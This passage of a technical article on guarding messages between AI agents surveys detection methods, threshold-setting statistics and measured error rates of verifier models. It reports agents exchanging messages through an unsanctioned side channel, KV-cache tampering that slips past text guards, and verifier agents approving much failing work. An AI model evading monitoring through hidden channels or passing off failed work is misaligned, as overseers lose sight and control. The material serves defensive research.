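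Containment also varied between frameworks. In LangGraph, each of the three modes contained 76.7% of the runs with a false security warning, so verifying more claims made no difference. Of the LangGraph runs with a false instruction, Speed contained 58.3%, compared with about 85% for the other two modes. The benefit of verification also depended on the task. On data analysis, Strict contained 98.9% of runs and Speed 83.1%. On school science questions, Speed contained slightly more than Strict (92.8% compared with 89.4%), though the difference could be chance.

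Speed's results are surprisingly good for a mode that verifies nothing. It can only block claims that contradict the confirmed part of the graph, so that part must already have contained relevant facts, presumably from the task description or the knowledge base. A system that starts without such facts would have more Yellow claims and might benefit less from this mode.

A guard that judges whole messages can remove useful content along with a false claim. AGrail, for example, replaces any message it flags as unsafe with a placeholder. When AutoGen agents received a false instruction, AGrail kept it out of the final result in 89.2% of runs, but none of those runs produced anything usable. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Xie and colleagues adapted AGrail, which was designed for another purpose. The control-flow guard, which checks whether one agent may hand over to another, was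 also designed for a different problem.

### Detection without rollback

To find out which parts of their guard mattered, Xie and colleagues removed one part at a time from the Strict version:

| Part removed | Contained | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 | 78 |
| Screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 | 52 |
| Blocking and rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 | 86 |
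| The whole guard | 2.2% | 7,365 | 41 |

Without blocking and rollback, the guard still split, screened and verified every claim. It used almost five times as many tokens as a run with no guard, but containment rose by less than one percentage point, so identifying false claims helped little when the next agent still received them. The result also casts some doubt on the uncertainty tags that Speed and Balanced attach to Yellow claims, although the researchers did not test the tags separately.

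Splitting matters less than blocking, but removing it still left more than half of the runs contaminated. (Xie and colleagues call the 40.0% highly variable because its standard deviation is 49 points. Any yes-or-no outcome with an average of 40% has that standard deviation, so it isn't a sign of unusual instability.)

These tests show that the guard can stop a claim that contradicts available evidence. They are less informative about errors that no reference covers, and the planted claims were not adapted to the guard. The measures don't include a false rejection rate for individual claims, so a run in which the guard blocked ten sound claims would still count as a success if the final result was usable.

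### Looking for unusual agents

Zhou, Wang and Yang's GUARDIAN looks for agents whose messages don't fit the rest of the conversation, rather than comparing claims with evidence. It represents the conversation as a graph in which each node is one agent in one round and each edge is a message to an agent in the next round. BERT, an older language model, turns each agent's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

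A neural network then compresses the graph and tries to rebuild it. It learns the common patterns and rebuilds them well, so a large error suggests that something is unusual. The network learns by minimising

*L* = *αL*ₐ + (1 − *α*)*L*ₛ

plus a term that encourages compression. *L*ₐ is the error in rebuilding the agents' messages, *L*ₛ is the error in rebuilding the links between them, and *α* sets how much each counts. After each round, GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest anomaly score. It needs no labelled examples of errors, and it continues to learn as the conversation goes on.

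In one example, four agents had to work out how many of 35 marbles were red. Their first answers were 5.95, 8, 6 and 8. GUARDIAN removed the agent that answered 5.95 and, after another round without agreement, the one that answered 6. The remaining two agreed on 8, the correct answer. No program checked the arithmetic. The method worked because only the correct answers matched. If three agents had made the same mistake, the one with the correct answer might have looked unusual.

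Zhou, Wang and Yang report that in tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, between 8.3% and 30.7% of removals mistakenly took out a correct agent, depending on the benchmark and the type of error. They argue that this does little damage because the other agents can make up for the loss. That is plausible in a debate where every agent answers the same question, but in the Boeing pipeline, removing the Researcher would leave the others without any figures.

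GUARDIAN's reported detection rates, between 66.9% and 94.7%, show how often a removal was justified. Each round scores one point if the agent GUARDIAN flagged was really faulty, and earlier rounds get more weight. The rates don't measure the share of faulty agents that GUARDIAN found, so one minus the detection rate is not a leak rate.

On mathematics problems, GUARDIAN was far more accurate than an ordinary debate, but its lead over DyLAN, a method that selects useful agents and stops once they agree, shrank with a better model. With GPT-3.5-turbo agents, GUARDIAN scored 56.2%, DyLAN 40.8% and ordinary debate 34.6%. With GPT-4o, GUARDIAN scored 78.5%, DyLAN 76.4% and ordinary debate 52.3%. Each test used 100 questions, repeated three times, so the two-point lead over DyLAN could be due to chance. GUARDIAN's accuracy with GPT-3.5-turbo also fell as the team grew, from 56.2% with four agents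 to 45.5% with seven, although Zhou, Wang and Yang describe its performance as consistent across team sizes.

Its great advantage is that scoring the graph takes little computation and removing an agent saves all of that agent's later calls to the language model. With interference between agents, an MMLU question took 19 seconds on average, compared with 29 in an ordinary debate, but mathematics problems took slightly longer, 45 seconds instead of 40. Every mode of the guard by Xie and colleagues made runs slower, but that guard can preserve a sound claim made by an agent that has also made a mistake.

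### What frameworks check by default

The built-in guardrails in OpenAI's agent framework, the Agents SDK, generally don't check messages between agents. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. If the Boeing pipeline ran as one such chain, an input guardrail would check the user's request before the Researcher started, and an output guardrail would check the report after the Reviewer approved it, but neither would check the cost figure the Researcher sent to the Analyst.

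The toolkit also has tool guardrails, which check a tool's input before the tool runs and its result afterwards. According to OpenAI, they run on every call to the tool they belong to. A tool guardrail could check the figures returned by a search of the filing, but not what the Researcher then writes about them. When one agent manages others and every tool call needs a check, OpenAI advises developers not to rely only on input and output guardrails.

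A failed input or output check raises an error, which stops the run unless the developer's program handles it. For sensitive tool calls, the toolkit can also save the run and pause it until a person approves or rejects the action. This built-in pause applies to tool calls, not to an agent's statements.

Pydantic's guardrails also check the two ends of a run. Input guardrails run on the first request to the model, and output guardrails run on the final output. A developer can cover the hand-overs by running each agent separately and checking its output in ordinary code before starting the next one, but then has to write those checks and decide what happens when one fails.

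### Messages that bypass the guard

A guard checks only the traffic that passes through it. Even if every official hand-over has a guard, agents with access to the same folder, database or website can exchange information there without sending a message. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A better verifier would not help with such traffic, so the designer has to remove the extra channel or put a guard on it too. Jing and colleagues also suggest dividing up shared memory and monitoring the pattern of communication.

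Some agents also communicate without text. When a language model processes a passage, it computes keys and values, which are sets of numbers, for each token and stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the passage again. Agents built on the same model architecture can pass this cache directly to each other. The receiver continues as if it had processed the passage itself, which saves computation and preserves information that a written summary might lose. But a text guard can't split the cache into claims, because the cache contains no sentences.

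A guard that reads only the text sent with a cache can miss changes to the cache itself. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) describes an earlier system that sent a short text and a cache through separate channels, so an attacker could alter the cache and leave the text intact.

Existing guards for caches address narrower problems than false content. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) try to stop a cache from revealing private information. They train one program to reconstruct an agent's private input from the cache and another to transform the cache so that it is harder to reconstruct the input but the cache remains useful. In one test with four agents using the Qwen3-4B model, the attack success rate fell from 87.1% to 21.6%, while the task score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The method does not check whether the information in the cache is true.

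Beheshti and Xu's own system checks whether anyone has tampered with the cache. The sender slightly changes the cache's numbers in a pattern that depends on a secret key, and a verifier that has the key looks for the pattern before the receiver uses the cache. They report 100% detection over 1,500 hand-overs, with no false positives. The pattern also depends on the input, so an attacker can't easily reuse an old cache for a new question, and the verifier rejected 99.8% of 500 such attempts. But like a matching checksum, the pattern shows only where the cache came from and that it arrived unaltered. If the Researcher misread Boeing's filing, its cache would still pass the check with the wrong cost figure in it.

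## How should a guard's threshold be set?

When a guard's check returns a score instead of a yes or no, the designer has to choose a threshold, the score at which the guard starts rejecting messages. This threshold determines both the false rejection rate *r* and the leak rate *l*.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose a guard scores the Researcher's messages from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious messages. The false claim that Boeing's costs were $71.2 billion gets 0.7. A correct message about another company gets 0.8, because that company's costs doubled after a merger, which makes the figure look implausible. Any threshold low enough to stop the first message also stops the second.

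Lowering a threshold can turn passes into rejections but never the reverse, so *r* can only rise and *l* can only fall. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and together the pairs form the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The table shows two such curves for an idealised guard. It assumes that the scores of sound and contaminated messages follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 3.3 standard deviations apart for the ordinary score and 4 for the better one.

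| False rejection rate | Leak rate, ordinary score | Leak rate, better score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 16% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the designer has to make the score better at separating contaminated messages from clean ones, for example by giving the judge the filing as well as the message.

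The available evidence limits how well any score can perform. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for the test that makes one kind of error as rarely as possible while keeping the other below a fixed limit. The best score is the likelihood ratio, which for a guard is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the message were contaminated than if it were sound. No other rule that uses the same evidence and has the same false rejection rate lets fewer contaminated messages through. In practice nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so real scores only approximate the ratio.

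### The cost rule

The best point on the curve depends on how much each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a message is contaminated, given everything the guard knows about it. A leak costs *C_L* and a false rejection costs *C_R*. Passing the message then has an expected cost of *pC_L*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C_R*. Rejecting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*C_R* < *pC_L*

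Adding *pC_R* to both sides gives *C_R* < *p*(*C_R* + *C_L*), so the guard should reject when

*p* > *C_R*/(*C_R* + *C_L*)

If a false rejection costs $1 and a leak costs $19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The guard should then reject a message with a 6% chance of being contaminated, even though it is very probably clean. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule and gives a similar example, in which a bank is right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

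Both costs are differences between the cost of passing a message and the cost of rejecting it. *C_L* is the extra cost of passing a contaminated message instead of rejecting it. If a leak does $20 of damage, but rejecting the message would have taken $1 of work to fetch the evidence again, *C_L* is $19.

The harm from a wrong decision can also vary from message to message. In Elkan's card example, a bank that approves a payment loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. Refusing the payment gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and costs $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. A guard could likewise use a lower threshold for a cost figure that a whole report depends on than for a number in a footnote.

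The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 5% of the messages scored at 5% turn out to be contaminated. A model's stated confidence may not meet this standard. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier gives probabilities that are too extreme but usually ranks cases correctly, and he recommends finding the cut-off for such scores by experiment. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), a single cut-off is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and separate cut-offs for different classes can do better. A guard might therefore use one cut-off for figures and another for explanations.

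### Holding doubtful messages

A guard can also hold a message for a closer check. The theory of this option goes back to machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) let the machine reject characters that were too badly printed. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss.

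If the closer check always gives the right answer and costs *C_H*, holding is better than passing when *pC_L* > *C_H*, and better than rejecting when (1 − *p*)*C_R* > *C_H*. The guard should therefore hold messages for which

*C_H*/*C_L* < *p* < 1 − *C_H*/*C_R*

If a leak costs $100, a false rejection $10 and a check $2, the guard passes messages with less than a 2% chance of being contaminated, rejects those above 80% and holds the rest for a check. Without the option to hold, it would reject everything above 9%. A cheap and reliable second check is therefore worth using on a wide range of messages. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a simple version of this idea when it merges instruction files for agents. One model judges whether two instructions conflict, and if its confidence in that judgment is below 0.65, a second model reviews the pair.

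### When is a fixed limit better?

Designers often can't weigh a false rejection against a leak, because the first may cause a few seconds of delay while the second loses money or a customer's trust, and there is no obvious common measure for these harms. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways to state the goal. A designer can set a penalty for rejection, set a maximum error rate among accepted items and accept as many as possible, or set a minimum share to accept and make as few errors as possible. All three lead to the same kind of rule, which rejects an item when its expected error exceeds a threshold, and they differ only in how the designer arrives at that threshold. A designer who sets a fixed limit instead of a penalty can therefore use the same kind of guard.

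A limit on the rejection rate is also the natural choice when review capacity is scarce. If rejected messages go to a person who can check 30 a day, the guard should send the 30 most suspicious, whatever the cost ratio. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) gives this kind of bottleneck as a reason for the limit, and credits Chow with the optimal rule for that case as well.

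Neyman and Pearson's approach, which limits one error rate, suits a designer who doesn't know the base rate. The cost rule needs *p*, which depends on how common contamination is, but *r* can be measured on sound messages alone. A team might therefore cap rejections at 1% of sound messages and accept the resulting leak rate. If leaks could do serious harm, the team would limit *l* instead. Neyman and Pearson compare the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner. They write that mathematics can show how to control each risk, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

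They also describe such a test as a "rule of behaviour" that limits how often its user will be wrong in the long run. The test doesn't give the probability that a particular message is contaminated. A guard that rejects only 1% of clean messages may still be wrong in most of its rejections if contamination is rare enough.

### The effect of the base rate

The table shows the expected results for a guard with *r* = 2% and *l* = 10% checking 1,000 messages, both if 5% of the messages are contaminated and if 0.5% are.

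| | *b* = 5% | *b* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated and rejected | 45 | 4.5 |
| Contaminated and passed | 5 | 0.5 |
| Sound and rejected | 19 | 19.9 |
| Sound and passed | 931 | 975.1 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 70% | 18% |
| Share of passed messages that are contaminated | 0.5% | 0.05% |

At the higher base rate, 45 of the 64 rejections are right. At the lower one, more than four in five are mistakes, although the guard itself hasn't changed. In general, the share of rejections that are right is

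*b*(1 − *l*) / [*b*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *b*)*r*]

A guard can still be useful when the share is low. At *b* = 0.5%, it prevents 4.5 leaks but makes 19.9 false rejections, which is worthwhile if a leak costs more than about 4.4 times as much as a false rejection. But the threshold is probably no longer the best one. The next table applies the ordinary score from the idealised curve to the same 1,000 messages, with a false rejection costing $1 and a leak $10.

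| Setting | Total cost at *b* = 5% | Total cost at *b* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | $500 | $50 |
| *r* = 0.5%, *l* = 22% | $117 | $16 |
| *r* = 1%, *l* = 16% | $88 | $18 |
| *r* = 2%, *l* = 10% | $69 | $25 |
| *r* = 5%, *l* = 4.5% | $70 | $52 |
| *r* = 10%, *l* = 2% | $105 | $101 |

The best settings in the table have an *r* of 2% or 5% when contamination is common, and 0.5% when it is rare. In the rare case, a guard that rejects 5% of sound messages does slightly worse than no guard. A threshold chosen in a fault-injection test, where a large share of messages are corrupt, will therefore be too strict for a system where corruption is rare.

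A designer who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities without retraining the classifier. Elkan's formula for this is simplest in terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each message's odds change in proportion to the overall odds of contamination. If *b* falls from 5% to 0.5%, the overall odds fall from 1:19 to 1:199, and a message that had a 50% chance of being contaminated now has about a 9% chance. The correction assumes that only the amount of contamination has changed, and that contaminated messages look the same as before.

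### False rejections over many hand-overs

A low false rejection rate can still interrupt many runs. If a run has ten hand-overs, each with an independent guard that rejects 2% of sound messages, the chance that at least one guard rejects something in an entirely sound run is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

To keep this below 5%, each guard would need an *r* of about 0.5%. On the idealised curve above, that raises each guard's leak rate from 10% to 22%.

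The guards' mistakes may not be independent, though. If all ten use the same model, and that model flags a company's unusual financial year as suspicious, they may all reject messages in the same run. If the guards always made their mistakes together, only 2% of sound runs would be interrupted. The average number of false rejections would still be 0.2 per run, the same as with independent mistakes, if runs continue after a rejection. Correlation concentrates the false rejections in fewer runs, where fixing one message doesn't help much because the next guard rejects the next message for the same reason.

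Correlation also matters when two guards check the same message and both have to pass it. If each has *r* = 2% and *l* = 10%, two independent guards together have a leak rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of about 4%. If they always agree, the rates stay at 10% and 2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, whatever the correlation, adding a second guard never raises the leak rate or lowers the false rejection rate. This makes it fairly safe to add an unreliable model judge to a deterministic check, because a judge that wrongly approves everything leaves the check's decisions unchanged. If approval by either guard were enough, the judge could let through messages that the deterministic check would have stopped.

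We don't know how correlated guards' errors are in practice. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their own companion work, in which two instances of one model attempted the same missions and both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. Those instances were carrying out missions, not checking messages, and guards may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to multiply the error rates of guards that share a model.

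### How to measure both rates

To measure a guard, a team needs one set of messages known to be sound, which gives *r*, and another known to be contaminated, which gives *l*. Bhardwaj and colleagues insist that teams report both, each with its own denominator, and that the labels not depend on the guard. If a team discards test items as "not really defective" because the guard passed them, it removes the leaks it is trying to count.

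The researchers tested programs that check the finished work of agents, such as invoices, software tests and contracts. They took work known to pass and edited it by fixed rules. Some edits destroyed the content, such as by emptying the file or replacing the text with filler, and others left the meaning intact. They labeled each edit before running any check. They also had five AI agents write 38 subtler defects, such as a contract clause that kept its heading but said the opposite of what was required. These agents saw the purpose of each check but not its code.

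The same approach would work on the Boeing pipeline. A tester could take messages already verified against the filings, then change a figure, delete a year or swap in another company's costs. To measure *r*, the tester would write "$63,100 million" instead of "$63.1 billion" or reorder the sentences, and see whether the guard still passed the message.

The measurements exposed 47 defects in checks that had already passed human review. One check for a set of accounts required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger met both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. A guard that compares every figure in a message with the filing has the same weakness, because it will let through a message with no figures.

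The test also mishandled 84 of 233 cases, in which a check reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected an empty or badly formed file. These difficult cases dropped out of the calculation, which is partly why the measured leak rate looked perfect. A team that measures a guard should therefore report every message the guard holds or fails to process.

After the repairs, the checks passed none of 209 defective items and rejected none of 62 sound ones. The researchers had repaired the checks using the same kinds of defects, so they did not take this as proof of quality. They froze the checks and tested them on a new kind of edit, which kept a document's structure but removed its content. In this test, the checks passed 14 of 60 defective items (23.3%). One check accepted a data processing agreement that had all the required headings but no text under them.

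The researchers originally counted 21 apparent leaks but found that seven of those items were mislabelled. One check required that a software test contain no fixed pauses, and emptying the test had removed the pauses, so the check was right to pass it. The researchers describe reviewing only the items that passed. Any mislabelled items among the rejected ones would still count as correct catches, so the true leak rate on these defects could be somewhat higher.

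False rejections are easy to overlook without measuring them. Before building the test, the researchers had found six faults by hand. The checks' documentation described three of the four that caused leaks, but neither of the two that caused false rejections. Six cases are far too few to estimate a general rate, but the pattern makes sense because programmers often know which errors a check will miss, and they can't warn about a legitimate input they didn't think of.

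### What zero leaks can show

A guard that leaks nothing in a test may still have a leak rate well above zero. If the true rate is *l*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *l*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest leak rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*l* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With zero leaks in 209 trials, the true leak rate could therefore still be as high as about 1.4%, and with zero false rejections in 62 trials, *r* could be as high as about 4.8%. Bhardwaj and colleagues report slightly higher limits, 1.8% and 5.8%, because they use a different formula. To show that a guard leaks less than 1% of contaminated messages, a team needs to test it on about 300 of them without a single leak. If only 0.5% of messages are contaminated, finding 300 would mean checking about 60,000 messages from normal traffic, so injected errors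 are very useful.

The 3/*n* rule covers only errors of the kind that the team tested. The 1.8% limit was calculated correctly for those errors, but the rate on new defects was 23.3%.

The rule also assumes that the team fixed the number of trials in advance. A team that checks the results after every batch and stops when they seem good enough needs a wider margin. In one calculation by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the upper limit on the leak rate was 6.6% if the results were checked only once and 19.2% if the limit had to hold for any number of checks.

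### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Measuring a guard shows how a chosen threshold performs. Conformal risk control works in the other direction and finds a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any prediction system with an adjustable degree of caution. To apply it to a guard, a team collects *n* contaminated messages, records their scores, and picks a maximum leak rate α. It then chooses the most lenient threshold for which

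(number of leaks + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 199 contaminated messages and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine, since (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. The extra 1 allows for the next message being a leak. With fewer than 19 messages, even zero leaks wouldn't satisfy the condition, and the guard would have to reject everything.

The method works with any score, but a poor score will need a very strict threshold, which will reject many sound messages. A team can instead limit *r* by applying the same formula to sound messages, which are easier to collect. One threshold can't keep both rates below arbitrary limits, because the two rates still lie on the same curve.

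The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and future messages, so a particular threshold may do worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks growths in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of growth pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the software missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it evidently exceeded the limit in many of them.

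The method also requires that making the guard stricter never increase the error being controlled. The leak rate meets this condition, but total cost doesn't, because it falls at first as the guard gets stricter and then rises as false rejections increase. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their basic method can fail badly in such cases. One remedy is to replace the error at each threshold with the worst error at that threshold or any stricter one, but this is useful only if the error rarely rises as the guard gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases its guarantees on stability, which is how much the expected error changes when one calibration example is added or removed.

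Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail for messages between agents. It means that every ordering of the calibration messages and the next message is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists it among the conditions of the theorem. A new model, a new type of source file or an attacker who adapts to the guard can break it.

Suppose that 90% of the contaminated messages in the calibration set contain a wrong figure, and the guard misses 2% of these. The other 10% lack some of the evidence, and the guard misses 32% of those. The overall leak rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, exactly at the limit. If a software update makes missing evidence as common as wrong figures, the leak rate rises to 17%, even though the guard and its threshold haven't changed. A change in the base rate alone wouldn't raise the leak rate, because the team calibrated the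 limit on contaminated messages only. It would still change the share of passed messages that are contaminated.

A team can watch for such changes by regularly checking a random sample of messages against their sources. The sample has to include messages that the guard passed, because only those can be leaks. Sampling finds leaks slowly when contamination is rare. In the example with *b* = 0.5%, only about one passed message in 2,000 is contaminated, so the team would also need to keep injecting new kinds of errors to test whether the threshold still works.

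## How often do current guards err?

Most published measurements concern verifiers that judge finished work, such as a repaired program or a completed refund. They are the nearest evidence for guards on messages between agents, but they are indirect. Finished work gives a verifier more to inspect than a message does, and it can be wrong in more ways. A few tests come closer to messages, but they cover narrow cases or count something else, as the 0.4% "false positive" figure for Singh and Pawar's numeric guards does.

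Leak rates in the four studies below range from under 3% to 77%, and false rejection rates from zero to half or more.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits software and data tasks among three agents and uses the operating system's permissions to keep them in their roles. A Planner reads the full requirements. An Executor edits and tests the files but sees only a short brief. A Verifier, which can't run commands, reads the requirements, the finished files and the Executor's test logs, then passes or fails the work. Afterwards a script grades the work, which passes only if it meets every check.

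The researchers tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles, with 25 tasks and three runs of each, or 2,025 runs in total. In the 1,083 runs that produced a verdict, the Verifiers approved 384 of 778 failing submissions and rejected 20 of 305 passing ones. That is a leak rate of 49.4% and a false rejection rate of 6.6%. The rates depended heavily on the model:

| Verifier | Runs with a verdict | Runs without one | *r* | *l* |
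|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 344 | 0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 476 | 18.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 122 | 3.3% | 36.3% |

GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest leak rate and gave about half of the verdicts, which lowers the overall leak rate. The simple average of the three models' leak rates is 57.8%. Because 72% of the submissions with a verdict were failing, most of the submissions the Verifiers approved (384 of 669) were failing.

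The 942 runs without a verdict are a bigger problem for the headline figure. Kim and colleagues attribute them to errors in the test software, timeouts and Verifiers that had not taken their turn. If every missing verdict counts as a correct rejection of failing work, the leak rate falls to 384/1,720, or 22.3%. The researchers call this the conservative estimate, and it applies to a system that stops work whenever the guard gives no verdict. If the system let that work through instead, the leak rate would be 1,326/1,720, or 77%, again assuming that all 942 submissions were failing. Some of them were probably sound, and stopping those would raise the false rejection rate. Because the guard gives no verdict in almost half of all runs, its leak rate depends on whether the designer chooses to stop or pass work in those cases.

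The grading script could also be at fault, so the researchers audited the tasks. On the 57 that met their standards, the leak rate was 38.7%, lower but still high. The leak rate also depends on the strict definition of passing. In a small comparison with people in the same roles, human verifiers approved all 11 team submissions, but none fully passed when the researchers graded them later. The median submission met 83% of the checks, and the later grading could not fully reproduce one kind of test. So some of the "failing" work that verifiers approve is nearly finished, and a receiver may or may not be able to use it.

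All three Verifiers were small models that are no longer current. Google has since released Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI has released GPT-6-astra. The test that produced the 49.4% figure also did not include Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model on the benchmark's leaderboard. The figure shows how badly an inexpensive verifier can do, and it may overstate the errors of a stronger one.

A weak Verifier can also make results worse. In a separate test on 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. In one task, the Verifier asked for an overly defensive change to a patch, and the Executor's rework broke a test. But Gemini-3 Flash was the worst of the three Verifiers, so the result may not hold for the others.

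*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* measured a simpler verifier on customer-service work. On the retail tasks, used earlier to illustrate the four outcomes, the verifier had a leak rate of 39% and a false rejection rate of 17%. The agents, and therefore their verifiers, ran on six models: a Claude Haiku, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GLM-4 Air and Flash, and Qwen Turbo. None of the six is a frontier model, and the two GLM-4 models are well behind GLM-5.2.

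In a smaller trial on airline bookings, the verifier rejected 25 of 41 invalid episodes, the same 61% as in retail. But it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones, or 41%. With so few correct episodes, the actual false rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

The verifier reviewed only episodes in which the conversation had ended normally, so the leak rate can include invalid episodes it never saw. When the researchers added the same verifier to a fuller system with planning, memory and repair, 53 of 91 invalid episodes escaped rejection, an apparent leak rate of 58%. The reported false-pass rate implies that 27 of the 53 never reached the verifier. It passed 26 of the 64 invalid episodes it did review (41%), similar to the 48 of 131 (37%) it passed when used on its own.

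### Checks that reject sound work

Programs written by models tend to fail in the opposite direction. In *VerifierBench*, a model reads a task's instructions, explores its environment, and writes a program to judge whether any attempted solution is correct. The researchers then run each program on hidden solutions. Across the 222 tasks, 1,566 of these solutions are correct, many of them reaching the right result by an unusual route, and 3,427 are faulty, including deliberate attempts to trick the program.

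All 19 models in the main comparison wrote programs that rejected faulty work more reliably than they accepted sound work. The programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of sound cases and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of faulty ones. GPT-6-astra, among the strongest models now available, ranked first overall, with a false rejection rate of at most 32.6% and a leak rate of at most 5.4%. These are upper limits because the benchmark also counts a crash, a timeout or a missing program as an error. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, did better still when run in Anthropic's coding tool, with a false rejection rate of at most 24.2% and a leak rate of at most 9.6%.

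The 33% false rejection rate comes mostly from programs that reject everything, and few programs turn away one sound item in three. In the batch mentioned earlier, which GPT-6-astra wrote under four conditions, the 68 to 75 programs that rejected everything caused 93.3% to 95.5% of the false rejections. On the remaining tasks, the false rejection rate was only about 2% to 4%. In nine other sets of programs, each from a different model, programs that rejected everything caused 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections.

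The programs that rejected everything also make the leak rate look better than it is, because they leak nothing. GPT-6-astra's average leak rate in the four conditions was 5% to 7%. Without those programs, it was roughly 7% to 11%.

The average therefore doesn't reliably show what a team would experience. If a program between the Researcher and the Analyst in the Boeing pipeline rejected every message, the Analyst would receive nothing and the fault would soon be obvious. The team could also find it beforehand by running the check on one message known to be sound. Any false rejections that remained after that test would be much rarer but harder to find, because they would affect only legitimate messages with some unusual feature.

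Acceptance rates also varied with the type of work. Averaged over the 19 models, the programs accepted 79.2% of sound tool calls, 40.2% of sound code changes and 27.7% of sound solutions that changed the state of an environment, such as a customer's order. A tool call is the closest of the three to a message with fixed fields, because it consists of a function name and a set of named values. The programs still failed to accept about a fifth of the sound tool calls.

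More reasoning brought little improvement. The benchmark's overall score is the sum of the acceptance and rejection percentages, minus 100. Increasing GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort raised that score by 0.5 points in one coding tool and lowered it by 1.3 in another. At high effort, the model more often used up the 20 test executions allowed per task, sometimes before it had written the program.

Checks written by people also err. The researchers began with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 because the original checks or answer keys were defective. Of these, 35 had a leak because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

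### What happens when the model changes

Replacing a guard's underlying model may unintentionally change the balance between the two errors. The clearest evidence comes from *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), in which verifiers received agents' output on 24 investment-banking tasks and a rubric for each task. Each rubric listed yes-or-no criteria in ordinary language, such as whether a figure matches its source. Two bankers independently judged each of the 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1%. A senior reviewer settled the rest and corrected other judgments where necessary.

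The researchers' own verifier, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the files and runs code to check them. With Gemini 3 Flash as its model, Gandalf wrongly rejected an average of 111 of the 1,633 criteria the work had met (6.8%) and wrongly accepted 115 of the 831 it had not met (13.8%). Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with the much newer GPT-6.1-Sol removed 92 of the wrong acceptances, lowering their rate to 2.7%, but added 155 wrong rejections, raising their rate to 16.3%.

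This change barely shows in the usual summary score, F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria that the verifier catches with the share of its rejections that are right. Dücker and colleagues report that F1 fell only from 0.864 to 0.849, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing the model had much the same effect as making the threshold stricter.

Whether the stricter model, GPT-6.1-Sol, is the better choice depends on how harmful a leak is compared with a false rejection, and on how many items are faulty. On these tasks, where a third of the criteria were unmet, it is better if a leak is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 5% of items were faulty and the two error rates stayed the same, a leak would have to be about 16 times as harmful.

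GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-6.1-Sol, also made Gandalf stricter. It cut wrong acceptances by 78 and added 44 wrong rejections, at about five times the cost of Gemini 3 Flash. In Archipelago, another verifier, the same replacement cut wrong acceptances by only 27 and added 238 wrong rejections. A team therefore can't assume that a model will affect two guards the same way. Adding a page of banking conventions and inspection rules to Gandalf's instructions made it reject criteria 2.2 percentage points more often, with no measurable gain in F1. A team that updates a guard's model or prompt should measure both error rates again.

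### The rates side by side

The table gives the main results, with the number of sound and faulty items behind each pair of rates.

| Study | Work judged | Verifier's model | *r* | *l* | Sound / faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
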